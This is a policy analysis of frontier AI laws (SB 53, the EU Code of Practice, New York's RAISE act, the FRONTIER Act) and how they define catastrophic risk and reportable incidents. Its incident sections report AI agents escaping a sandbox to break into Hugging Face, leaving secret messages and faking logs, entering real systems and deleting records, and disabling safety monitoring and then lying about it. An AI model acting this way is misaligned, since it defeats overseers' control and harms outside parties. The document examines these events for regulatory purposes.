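The company may proceed only if it finds both the individual risks and the overall risk acceptable. Otherwise it must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, or add safeguards and repeat the assessment. CSET notes that companies still decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable, but it sees some protection in making them define their criteria in advance, because they can't then adjust the criteria for each release. This protection is limited because companies can revise their frameworks, though they must explain each revision and show it to the AI Office.

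The Code also relaxes some duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with one the company has already assessed. A model qualifies if it scores no higher on the relevant benchmarks, shows no other sign of greater risk and creates no materially different scenario. The imagined model would not qualify for biology, cyber offence or manipulation because it is better than its predecessors at all three.

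| Stage | SB 53 | Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing risks | Risks that meet the definition of catastrophic risk | Four specified risks, plus any others the company identifies as systemic |
| Setting thresholds | The company sets them; they need not be measurable | The company sets them; they must be measurable for the four specified risks |
| Estimating probability and severity | Not required | Required, in numbers or words |
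| Deciding on release | The company follows its framework | The company proceeds only if it finds the risks acceptable |
| Informing the public | Framework, and summaries of assessments for each new model | Summaries, but only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk |
| Informing the government | Summaries of assessments of internal use | Full framework and full report on each model |

### What outsiders can see

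The Code requires companies to give the regulator more information than SB 53 does, but the public less. Signatories must send the AI Office their unredacted framework within five business days of approving it. They must also send a "Model Report" by the time they release a model, with only the redactions that national security laws require. If the AI Office believes a signatory is acting in good faith, it can accept an interim report and wait up to 15 business days for the rest.

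The Model Report must contain much more than California's summaries. The company must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable and describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. It must also provide all the test results that matter for understanding the risks, with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. These samples could help the AI Office notice, for example, that a model failed a test because of a software error rather than a lack of ability.

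The public may see little of this. Signatories publish summaries only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and can leave out sensitive commercial information. CSET objects that this greatly limits outside scrutiny.

A company that publishes no test for manipulation may still have run one and reported it to the AI Office in confidence. For catastrophic risk, the lack of a published assessment is stronger evidence that the company made none, because SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to publish at least a summary of each assessment it makes under its framework for a newly released model.

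### Who has signed the Code

Most leading Western developers have signed the Code. In August 2025, the European Commission's list of signatories included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter.

Meta, which declined to sign, can propose its own method of complying with the Act. It has not committed to defining measurable tiers or to treating manipulation as a systemic risk in every case. According to CSET, companies that sign get less administrative work and more legal certainty.

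### Which risks the companies cover

In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI, compared companies' safety frameworks with the Code. The comparison used versions dated from April to September 2025, before SB 53 took effect. Several companies have since changed their frameworks, so the table adds the main changes known by mid-2026.

| Company | Risks covered in 2025 | Figures for deaths or damage in 2025 | Later changes or findings |
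|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | CBRN weapons and autonomous AI research; cyber operations under study | None mentioned | A legal framework of December 2025 covers cyber offence, CBRN, sabotage by AI and loss of control |
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | Thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars | A legal framework of May 2026 covers the Code's four risks and uses figures of 50 deaths and $1 billion |
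| Google DeepMind | CBRN, cyber, harmful manipulation, AI research; misalignment at an exploratory stage | None mentioned | Version 3.1, of April 2026, adds a new level of capability to track |
| Meta | Cybersecurity, chemical and biological weapons | None mentioned | Provisions on loss of control |
| xAI | Malicious use and loss of control | Yes, for both deaths and economic damage | Reviewers found no procedure linking its thresholds to release decisions |

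In 2025, the companies agreed most about weapons and cyberattacks. All five covered help with biological weapons in some form and at least considered cyberattacks. They differed much more on risks from a model's own behavior. Meta, for example, started its framework with catastrophic outcomes, then identified the abilities that could cause them, and prioritized chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks.

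The Institute found no published safety framework from three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

### One framework for both laws

OpenAI uses one document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), to comply with California's law and to summarize its framework under the EU Code. The document defines "systemic" risks to include both the catastrophic risks of SB 53 and the systemic risks of the AI Act. OpenAI published the document on 28 May and presented an older voluntary policy, the Preparedness Framework, as the foundation for its safety work.

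The document's definition of severe harm includes a model contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage from a single incident. It leaves out serious injuries, which SB 53 counts. The omission is probably only a matter of shorter wording, since the document also includes a commitment to manage catastrophic risk as California defines it.

The legal thresholds are far below those in OpenAI's voluntary 2025 framework, which refers to "thousands" of deaths. That means at least 2,000, or 40 times the legal figure of 50. The lower threshold may have little effect on biological testing, because a model that could help a beginner make a dangerous pathogen could contribute to 60 deaths or 60,000. It could matter more for cyberattacks, since an attack on a few hospitals might kill 60 people but almost certainly not thousands.

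Combining the two laws also leads OpenAI to test for more than SB 53 requires. OpenAI's cyber category includes making attacks much easier for "malicious actors", whether or not a person directs the model. A model reaches the second of three tiers if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or find and exploit useful software flaws. The category covers a criminal who supervises a ransomware attack on hospitals, which SB 53 probably leaves out.

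It is less clear whether California could punish OpenAI for breaking a promise that goes beyond SB 53. The law requires developers to comply with their frontier AI frameworks, and OpenAI has designated the whole document as its framework. But the law defines a framework as a set of protocols for catastrophic risk, so OpenAI could argue that the state cannot enforce the parts that concern only EU law, such as those on manipulation.

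For CBRN weapons, OpenAI measures how much a model adds to the tools available in 2021. A model reaches the second tier if it gives beginners with some technical background meaningful help, beyond that baseline, in making a known biological or chemical threat. The baseline predates ChatGPT's release in 2022, so a model's help still counts even if recent chatbots give the same help. SB 53 has a similar effect because it does not count other foundation models as public sources.

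OpenAI does much less work on nuclear and radiological weapons, although both are on the California and EU lists. It says that much of the knowledge needed is classified and that anyone building a nuclear weapon would also need materials that are very hard to get. Those are good reasons to give biology priority, but as a result one of the legal categories gets little testing.

The third set of tiers is for loss of control, which in this document also includes the autonomous crimes in SB 53. A model is in the highest tier if it outperforms leading experts on most complex projects and can hide its behavior so well that monitoring cannot reliably detect it. OpenAI describes these tiers as exploratory, except for risks from AI self-improvement. Parts of them would also be hard to measure, because a low score proves less when a model is better at hiding its abilities during a test.

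OpenAI looks at all the evidence together, including test scores and work by human experts. It has sometimes treated a model as crossing a threshold because it could not rule out that the model had done so. This approach provides the kind of safety margin the Code asks for, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to predict from the published tiers how OpenAI will classify a model.

### Why some companies keep two documents

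Anthropic also separates its legal obligations from its voluntary policy. On 19 December 2025, it became the first major AI company to explain how it would comply with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Anthropic described its Frontier Compliance Framework as its document for SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements". Its older Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary and sets out what the company thinks best practice should be, even where that differs from the law.

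Anthropic probably keeps two documents partly because SB 53 makes a company's framework binding. If Anthropic made an ambitious promise in its legal framework and failed to keep it, the state could seek a penalty. A promise in a separate voluntary policy carries less legal risk, although a company still cannot legally make materially misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk. As a result, the strongest commitments may be in a document the state cannot enforce.

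Google DeepMind has moved its framework closer to the EU's terms. The overview in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) refers to severe risks from "high-impact capabilities", a phrase used in the AI Act. Google DeepMind (2025) had already added "explicit determinations of risk acceptability" to its assessments, which is close to what the Code requires in its third step.

METR's template combines the two laws in more detail, marking which passages come from the Code or the AI Act, which come from SB 53 and which are additional practices. Most of the procedure comes from the Code, with a separate section for reports on internal use. METR does not endorse the template as sufficient to make risks acceptable, but it shows that a company can meet both sets of requirements without writing two unrelated procedures.

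### Harmful manipulation

Published practice differs most from the Code on manipulation. Signatories must assess manipulation before every full release decision, using measurable tiers. SB 53 has no equivalent category, so it would require a company to consider persuasion only if persuasion could contribute to a listed event, such as large-scale theft by deception.

Google DeepMind has gone furthest of the five. In September 2025 it added harmful manipulation to its framework, defining it as the misuse of a model to substantially change beliefs and behavior in high-stakes situations. A representative told Axios that the company had developed new evaluations involving human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). Using human participants matters because a model can write arguments that look persuasive to another AI but have little effect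 on people.

OpenAI lists manipulation among its four risks but has no tiers for it. It calls its approach "exploratory" and argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. Anthropic left persuasion out of its commitments in 2025 because it thought the ability was not understood well enough, and it did not mention persuasion when announcing the new legal framework.

OpenAI's public position is hard to reconcile with Measure 4.1, which makes no exception for specified risks that are difficult to measure. If the published document is only a summary, the version sent to the AI Office may contain risk tiers for manipulation. But those tiers are unlikely to be settled, because OpenAI writes that it is at an early stage of developing a way to assess manipulation.

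OpenAI's practical argument has some merit. The success of an influence campaign depends on fake accounts, the choice of audience and repeated contact over weeks, and a laboratory test can reproduce little of this. Monitoring can catch real campaigns as they happen, but only while the company runs the model on its own computers, so it would not help if someone stole the weights. The Code also calls for monitoring to supplement tests, not replace them.

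### Discrimination and other harms to rights

OpenAI's legal framework has no category for discrimination, loss of privacy or other harm to fundamental rights. In the Institute's 2025 comparison, none of the five companies' main categories covered these harms either.

This does not prove that a signatory has broken the Code, because the company may have considered discrimination, concluded that it was not systemic, and explained this to the AI Office in its Model Report. Companies also run bias tests that are not part of their safety frameworks and publish some of the results in system cards. But OpenAI's framework has no tier for discrimination, so it sets no point at which biased behavior would stop a release.

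In an early version of METR's template, the imagined developer promised to list in its model cards the risks it had considered and its reasons for including or excluding each one. If companies did this, readers could at least tell whether a company that left out discrimination had examined it first.

### How good the assessments are

The most recent comparison across companies is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July using evidence up to 3 June. Seven outside experts graded nine companies. For risk assessment, which covers tests companies have carried out, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C+, Meta a D+ and xAI a D-. For the quality of their safety frameworks, Anthropic received a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D.

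The reviewers praised Anthropic's tests of whether models could do AI research on their own or scheme against their developers, and its effort to bring out the models' full abilities. OpenAI came first overall in risk assessment because it ran a broader set of tests and worked with various outside testers. This is an improvement on July 2025, when CSET cited research in which fewer than half of the companies reviewed reported substantive tests for dangers such as biological or cyber terrorism.

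The reviewers mainly criticize the frameworks' thresholds. The Index recommends that Anthropic replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones, and that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta make theirs measurable. This matters most for the three of these four companies that signed the Code, which explicitly requires measurable thresholds. A vague threshold is still a weakness under SB 53, but it probably doesn't violate the law.

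The reviewers found no procedure at xAI connecting a crossed threshold to a release decision, and no test data on AI research. The missing procedure could be a problem under both systems, because SB 53 requires a framework to describe how the company reviews its assessments when deciding whether to release a model, and the Code allows a release only after a finding that the risks are acceptable. xAI did not answer the Institute's survey, so it may have an internal procedure that the reviewers did not see.

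The Index also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if they approach a danger threshold. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. SB 53 allows such changes if the company publishes and justifies them. The Code is stricter, at least as written, because it bars a signatory that finds a risk unacceptable from proceeding just because a competitor has.

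Others have criticized how much depends on a company's own judgment. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the April 2026 update, supports the new capability levels and higher security standard. But it describes the governance section as thin and accountability outside the company as limited. The Index similarly found it unclear which body inside Google DeepMind could stop a release without senior executives' agreement.

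These grades do not measure legal compliance. The reviewers applied their own standards, which are in some ways more demanding than the law, and relied on public documents and the companies' survey answers. Mistral, for example, signed the Code but received an F for its safety framework, and the Index urged it to publish a full one. Mistral might have given the AI Office a framework that it did not publish, which the Code can allow, but only the AI Office could check this.

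### The federal test of benefits against risks

Unlike SB 53, the FRONTIER Act would require a judgment about whether a company's safeguards are adequate. Under the July text from the U.S. House of Representatives, safeguards are adequate if a model's "anticipated benefits" outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both. The sponsors may have changed this test in the updated version they announced in November.

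Each very large frontier developer would have to hire a licensed verifier to apply this test. The verifier would have access to staff, systems and unredacted records, and would report at least every six months. If the verifier recommended corrections, the company would have 14 days to describe its response. The separate annual audit for large frontier developers would check only whether the company had complied with its own framework.

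The simplest form of the test compares a model's expected benefit with its expected harm, each calculated by multiplying the size of an outcome by its probability. Suppose a model is expected to produce $50 billion in benefits and has a 10% chance of contributing to an attack that kills 30,000 people. The expected number of deaths is 3,000. At the Department of Transportation's figure of $13.7 million per life, the expected harm is about $41 billion, which is less than the expected benefit, so the model passes.

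Many people would consider a 10% chance of 30,000 deaths unacceptable whatever the benefits. The bill does not require verifiers to convert lives into money or use this formula, and a verifier could give extra weight to disasters. But the definition doesn't require this, so two verifiers could reach opposite conclusions about the same model. Federal regulations would set minimum requirements for assessments and might settle the question.

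The test also does not separately require companies to reduce risk where doing so is cheap. If a $10 million safeguard would halve the chance of the attack, the company could leave it out and still pass, because the benefits already outweigh the risk. The Code's rules for deciding whether a risk is acceptable do not mention benefits. A signatory could still consider them when setting its own criteria, but would have to justify this to the AI Office.

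The comparison also counts only catastrophic risks, while it seems to count all expected benefits, including profits and medical discoveries. If a model discriminated against millions of job applicants, or contributed to hundreds of deaths in separate incidents, those harms would not count. Any gap in the definition of catastrophic risk would therefore make a model look better.

The benefits would also be hard to estimate before release, and the companies would know the most about them. Drug regulators weigh benefits against risks too, but they have clinical trial results for both. A verifier would have company forecasts for the benefits and, for the risks, estimates of events that have never happened. The bill tries to protect verifiers' independence with rules on conflicts of interest. A verifier could also lose its license if a model it had approved turned out to fail the test.

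Failing the test would not automatically stop a release. The verification section's penalties cover companies that do not hire a verifier, refuse it access or fail to respond to its findings, but not companies whose safeguards the verifier finds inadequate. If the failure created an imminent catastrophic risk, the verifier would have to refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours for a possible emergency order.

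To issue such an order, the Secretary would need to find only a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, regardless of the model's benefits, so a model could pass the verifier's test and still be suspended. According to the Future of Life Institute, the Commerce Department used an export-control directive in June 2026 to suspend Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its release. The FRONTIER Act would create a specific power to suspend models and require the Secretary to give written reasons for a final order.

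## When an event must be reported

Frontier AI laws also require developers to report certain events to the authorities. The three US states call such an event a "critical safety incident", and the EU AI Act calls it a "serious incident". The US definition relies partly on the definition of catastrophic risk, so some gaps in that definition reappear in the reporting rules. The EU definition doesn't refer to systemic risk, and a single death can qualify as a serious incident.

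### Critical safety incidents

According to AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), four kinds of event are critical safety incidents:

- Model weights: unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or changing or copying them without permission, results in death or bodily injury
- Catastrophic harm: harm results from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk"
- Loss of control: a developer or user loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury
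- Deception: a frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk", outside a test designed to elicit this behavior

The current text from the New York State Senate has the same list. Only deception is reportable before anyone has suffered harm.

Under the clauses on weights and loss of control, one injury is enough to require a report, even if it isn't serious. That is far below the threshold of 50 casualties in the definition of catastrophic risk. If an agent running a warehouse ignored an order to stop and a machine broke a worker's arm, the developer would probably have to report it. The developer would not have to report an incident in which the agent destroyed $900 million of stock without hurting anyone, because these two clauses don't cover property damage and the loss is too small to be catastrophic.

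Deliberate misuse can also go unreported. Suppose a model gives a customer expert help with a nerve agent that kills 20 people. Nobody has stolen the weights or lost control of the model, so only the catastrophic-harm clause could apply. On the most natural reading, that clause would apply here only if more than 50 people had died or suffered serious injuries. A regulator could argue that the attack might easily have killed hundreds, and that the 20 deaths resulted from that larger risk. The wording leaves some room for this argument, but a developer could reasonably reject it.

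Under SB 53, the theft of a model's weights may go unreported for months. Suppose a criminal group copies the weights in March and uses the model in October to disable a hospital's equipment, killing one patient. SB 53 does not require the developer to report the theft in March. The developer's duty to report begins when it discovers that the theft led to a death. It may never discover this, because it cannot see what the thieves do on their own computers.

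SB 53's 24-hour rule for imminent dangers does not fill this gap, because it covers only critical safety incidents. A theft that has not yet hurt anyone doesn't count as one, even if the developer knows that the thieves are planning an attack. Most companies would surely call the police even though SB 53 would not require it.

### Reporting before anyone is hurt

New York's repealed text required developers to report "safety incidents", and nobody had to be hurt. According to the New York State Senate's *RAISE act* (2025), an incident had to provide "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". It also had to involve one of the following:

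- a frontier model acting on its own, other than at a user's request
- the theft, malicious use, accidental release or escape of its weights, or unauthorized access to them
- a critical failure of technical or administrative controls
- unauthorized use of the model

The March theft would probably have qualified immediately, since criminals with a powerful model are more likely to cause a disaster. But the text didn't specify a baseline for measuring the increase in risk. A developer that had predicted its model might escape could have argued that an actual escape revealed nothing new. This argument seems weak, because an event that confirms a prediction is still evidence for it.

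The July text of the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, keeps California's list of reportable events but removes the injury requirement for two of them. Any unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights would count, and so would any loss of control, even without evidence of increased risk. The sponsors' June draft had also dropped the need for actual harm, and the Future of Privacy Forum contrasted this with all three state laws. That draft left out deception, which the July bill restored.

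The bill doesn't define "loss of control". The term clearly covers an agent that escapes from its developer's network, but it might also cover one that keeps working for a minute after its user tells it to stop. An employee who opens a folder of model weights without permission would also cause a reportable incident. A company running millions of agents could have to report thousands of minor events, or it could adopt its own narrow definition. The bill lets the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security set formats and procedures for reports, which might allow companies to report minor events together.

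California faces a milder version of this problem. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, concludes that the state will need to ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents. It also lists how to triage incident information as one of the state's important early choices. Wider definitions would bring in more information, but the state would then need more staff to separate warnings from routine faults.

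### Serious incidents in the EU

Under Article 3(49) of the AI Act, as published by the European Commission, an event or fault involving an AI system is a serious incident if it causes one of these outcomes, directly or indirectly:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
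- serious harm to property or the environment

The clause on fundamental rights sets no minimum size for an incident. Discrimination by one employer's hiring tool is probably too limited to be a systemic risk, but it could still be a serious incident. Read literally, the clause would cover even one unlawful rejection.

The infrastructure clause covers only irreversible disruption. Engineers usually restore power after a blackout, so a week without electricity might not qualify. Any deaths or serious property damage it caused would still count under the other clauses.

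The word "indirectly" brings in many harms that the American laws leave out. For example, if a chatbot encouraged a vulnerable user to attempt suicide and the user died, the death could count as a serious incident. SB 53 probably would not require a report, since nobody had tampered with the weights or lost control of the model in the usual sense.

### How the Code applies this to models

Article 3(49) refers to AI systems, such as a finished chatbot or hiring tool, but the Code of Practice is for companies that provide the underlying models. Commitment 9 of the Code connects the two by covering harm that "the involvement of their model" led to, directly or indirectly. According to Samwald and colleagues, a signatory must also report if it suspects such a connection "with reasonable likelihood".

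A company that sells access to a model may never hear what happened to its customers' users. Signatories must therefore check sources such as police and media reports, social media posts and incident databases. They must also tell users and the companies that build on their models how to report incidents directly. SB 53 doesn't list sources to check, but it requires a large developer's framework to describe how the developer identifies critical safety incidents.

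The Code also requires much more detail than California's reporting form, which covers the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a model. A signatory must describe the victims, the chain of events and its own response. It must later add an analysis of the root cause, including the model's inputs and outputs and any safeguards that failed. The Code states that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which may make companies less reluctant to report.

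Measure 9.3 also requires signatories to report a "serious cybersecurity breach" within five days, a trigger that is not in Article 3(49). Such breaches include cyberattacks, the theft of model weights, and a model copying its own weights to an outside computer. Under this measure, the March theft would be reportable before any patient died.

However, the Code provides that the Act's definitions prevail over its own. A signatory could argue that a breach is reportable only if it also leads to an outcome listed in the Act, and that Measure 9.3 only sets a faster deadline for those cases. The broader reading, that a breach is reportable even without such an outcome, seems better because the measure lists breaches separately from deaths and property damage, and because signatories are meant to interpret the Code in light of its aim of reducing systemic risk. But a company that did not sign,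 such as Meta, could rely on the Act's list alone.

A near miss is a situation that could have become a serious incident but did not. Signatories don't have to report one separately, but they must consider near misses when they identify risks, and review their framework early if a near miss suggests that a model's risks are unacceptable. If a serious incident later occurs, they must include any related pattern of near misses in the report.

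### The Hugging Face break-in

The first prominent test of SB 53's reporting rule came in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the model-hosting company Hugging Face. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking ability with some safeguards turned off. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* (2026) reports that the models escaped from an isolated environment and searched for the answers to the test. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI linked it to its own testing.

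California's position is that OpenAI did not have to report the break-in. An official from the Governor's Office of Emergency Services testified on 10 August at the California Assembly's joint hearing, *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026). He told legislators that the incident "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

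Three of SB 53's clauses support him. The clauses on weights and loss of control require death or injury, and the accounts mention neither. Nothing suggests damage near $1 billion. The deception clause is harder to rule out. An investigation by the research groups METR and Redwood Research found that the agents, about 700 of which joined the attack, had left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their activity logs. Faking logs looks very much like a deceptive way to defeat monitoring.

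KQED reported that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the statute's wording seems narrower. It excludes an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deception of the developer, and OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking. OpenAI could reply that a hacking test without safeguards invites a model to defeat any obstacle, including monitoring. But this argument would extend the exclusion to almost anything a model does during such a test.

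The deception must also demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Secret coordination among hundreds of agents that falsify records and attack an outside company is good evidence that similar agents could attack something more important, such as a power grid. But the attack was aimed only at getting test answers, and breaking into one company is much easier than causing $1 billion in damage. The case for requiring a report seems somewhat stronger, although the statute gives no standard for "materially".

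METR and Redwood published their findings in late August, after the official had testified. The office gave no sign of changing its position afterwards. In September, a spokesperson told Mission Local that the law was not meant to make AI companies report every cybersecurity incident.

OpenAI said it had contacted law enforcement and other government bodies about the break-in, and California's Attorney General announced an investigation. OpenAI then asked the state to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Senator Wiener, who wrote SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, believes that SB 1047 would have covered the incident.

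### Other incidents in 2026

The table applies each text to four sets of events, assuming the text was in force and covered the company. The answers are an analysis of the wording, not official decisions. Only the California answer for Hugging Face reflects a public statement by the responsible agency.

| Event | SB 53, and the current New York and Illinois laws | New York S6953-B (repealed) | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | EU Code of Practice |
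|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models break into Hugging Face | California said no; arguable as deception | Probably | Yes, as loss of control | Probably, as a cybersecurity breach |
| Claude models enter outside systems during tests | Probably not | Probably | Arguable | Arguable, because the tests took place before release |
| An OpenAI agent breaches a Medicare portal | Probably not | Arguable | Probably, as loss of control | Arguable, depending on how serious the breach was |
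| OpenAI agents weaken safety monitoring | Arguable for the agent that lied | Arguable | Probably, as loss of control | Probably not; a near miss at most |

Anthropic's September 2026 assessment describes four incidents in which Claude models entered real organizations' systems during hacking exercises. Unlike in the Hugging Face break-in, the models did not break out of their test environment. Anthropic had told them they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. One model downloaded a company's user data in bulk and deleted records, and another kept going despite strong evidence that its targets were real.

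According to Anthropic, no injury occurred and it found no attempt to hide evidence, so SB 53 probably would not require a report. But when Anthropic later ran a new monitoring system on the most worrying case, the model's written reasoning led the monitor to wrongly classify the targets as simulated. SB 53 doesn't define deception, but the ordinary meaning probably excludes misleading a monitor unintentionally. The Code's definition, however, covers behavior that systematically produces false beliefs in others, and it doesn't mention intent.

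Whether Anthropic had lost control is also debatable, which matters for the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic had told the models to hack, and they pursued nothing beyond the exercises they were given. One stopped its attack after identifying its surroundings as real. But Anthropic had not authorized attacks on real companies. The repealed New York text would have applied more easily, because the test environment's isolation had failed and Anthropic wrote that its earlier checks had given no warning of misalignment this severe.

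Under EU law, it is also unclear whether the duty to report covers tests run before a model's release. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research or development before they are on the market. Anthropic's incidents occurred in the kind of test it runs before release, so a company could argue that the duty had not begun. However, Commitment 9 covers serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", and the Code elsewhere includes development in that lifecycle. The American laws avoid this problem because a model can count as a frontier model before its release.

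One of the four incidents happened in January, but Anthropic's first search missed it and the company found it only in August. California's deadline runs from the day a developer discovers an incident, and New York's from the day it has enough facts to reasonably believe one occurred. A company that never searches its records may therefore never miss a deadline, though the Code's duty to track incidents makes failing to search harder to defend. Anthropic eventually searched about 481 million transcripts, far more than any of these texts clearly requires.

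The Medicare breach happened in June, but the Australian government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". A privacy breach without injury does not qualify under SB 53, because its weights clause protects the developer's model, not the data of people whose systems a model enters. Under the Code, OpenAI could argue that a breach with minor effects was not "serious", while a regulator could argue that it was, because health records are sensitive. Even if one of these texts required a report, the report would normally go to an American or EU authority, not to the Australian government or the patients.

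The monitoring cases caused no reported harm outside OpenAI. ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two agents that treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of them then falsely denied doing so. SB 53 covers deception used "to subvert" controls. This agent lied after it had already weakened the controls, but the lie could still qualify if it helped keep them weak. The other agent apparently did not lie, so its conduct would not count, even if it weakened the monitoring just as much.

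OpenAI thought the agents might simply have been too persistent but had no satisfying explanation, so it is hard to judge whether the episode showed a material increase in catastrophic risk. The EU test is simpler. An event is a serious incident only if it leads to one of the listed harms or, on the broader reading of the Code, to a serious cybersecurity breach. The EU has no clause for a model that deceives its developer before any harm occurs.

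### Reports filed so far

No incident report filed under SB 53 or the Code appears to be public. California exempts these reports from its public records law, and the Code refers to the AI Act's confidentiality rules. From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly report with anonymized, combined information on the incidents it has reviewed. New York's equivalent yearly report starts in 2028.

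The California report may not show whether companies are complying. If it lists no incidents, perhaps none qualified, or perhaps developers read the definition narrowly without disclosing their reasons. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Members of the public can also report incidents, but the office is required to review only developers' reports.

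The EU's rule may have applied to an incident in Germany. In September, Reuters linked OpenAI to a previously undisclosed May incident in which autonomous agents hijacked a German website, according to Mission Local. OpenAI has signed the Code, so if the hijacking was a serious cybersecurity breach, the company would have had five days to notify the AI Office after learning of its model's role. Whether it notified the office does not appear to be public.

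## Harms left outside, and whether the definitions should be wider

A harm outside a frontier law's definition can still be illegal under other laws, as biased hiring is under discrimination law. But many of these other laws apply only after someone has been harmed, or bind the businesses that use a model rather than its developer.

### Suicides linked to chatbots

A Lebanese father is suing OpenAI in San Francisco over the suicide of his 15-year-old son, which he blames on conversations with ChatGPT about dark philosophical themes. His suit is one of 33 coordinated suits against the company, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* describes a suit in which a mother blames the chatbot's design for her daughter's death. These are allegations,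 and a court may find that other causes mattered more.

The American definition leaves out such deaths because each is a separate incident, so even hundreds do not add up to a catastrophe. A conversation that encourages suicide is also not a listed event, because California normally treats encouraging a suicide as a different crime from murder. If a chatbot with a billion users contributed to one suicide a year for every 10 million users, the definition would exclude all 100 deaths a year, even though that is about twice its threshold.

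The EU's Code of Practice lists public mental health among its examples of risks that signatories must consider. A signatory can still decide that the risk is not systemic, for instance because older chatbots pose the same danger.

For now, the main remedy is a lawsuit. Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal advocacy group, filed three suits in October that accuse OpenAI of negligence. California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators to have a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content, and it lets injured users sue. However, the operator of a general assistant could argue that its product is not a companion chatbot. In the EU, a new product liability directive covers software and medically recognized psychological harm, but only for products placed on the market from 9 December 2026.

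### Sexual deepfakes

"Nudification" apps turn an ordinary photo of someone into a realistic nude image. The ten leading sites drew more than 38 million visits worldwide in October 2026, over six million of them from the EU, according to research reported in NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026).

Non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material fall outside the American definition because making them is not a listed event. The EU's Code gives both as examples of possible systemic risks, but the strict reading of Article 3(65) would exclude them because small image generators can make them.

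The EU's legislators dealt with the problem by banning nudification apps. The European Commission's November 2025 proposal for the Digital Omnibus did not include the ban. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, traces it to the Council, which represents the member states, and the Parliament, which added similar bans at the same time. The two institutions reached a deal in May 2026, which the Commission welcomed in *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026). The ban took effect on 2 December, as the Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) announced.

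The new clause prohibits selling, supplying or using an AI system that generates realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A companion clause covers child sexual abuse material. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the bans also apply to systems built for other purposes if such images are a foreseeable output and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. A general image generator can therefore be banned even if it isn't advertised for making nude images. The bans don't require proof of a significant market impact, a spread across the value chain or an advanced capability.

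Enforcement has barely begun. On the day the ban took effect, nine of the ten leading sites were still online, and the other, governed by Estonian law, appeared to have closed. The Commission has asked Apple, Google and Meta how they are preventing the spread of these tools.

The United States has no equivalent federal ban on the tools. The Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish such images and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request, so it applies after someone has made the image.

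### Election manipulation

Two days before New Hampshire's primary in January 2024, thousands of voters received a phone call in which an AI clone of Joe Biden's voice urged them not to vote. The Federal Communications Commission fined the political consultant behind the calls $6 million.

The American definition would not cover even a much larger campaign, because an election can be stolen without deaths, injuries or property damage. The EU covers this harm better than any of the other five. Samwald and colleagues include harmful manipulation among the four risks that signatories must always assess, and they mention capabilities that could "undermine democratic processes". But the New Hampshire calls needed only a voice-cloning tool, and neither frontier law applies to such a specialized tool.

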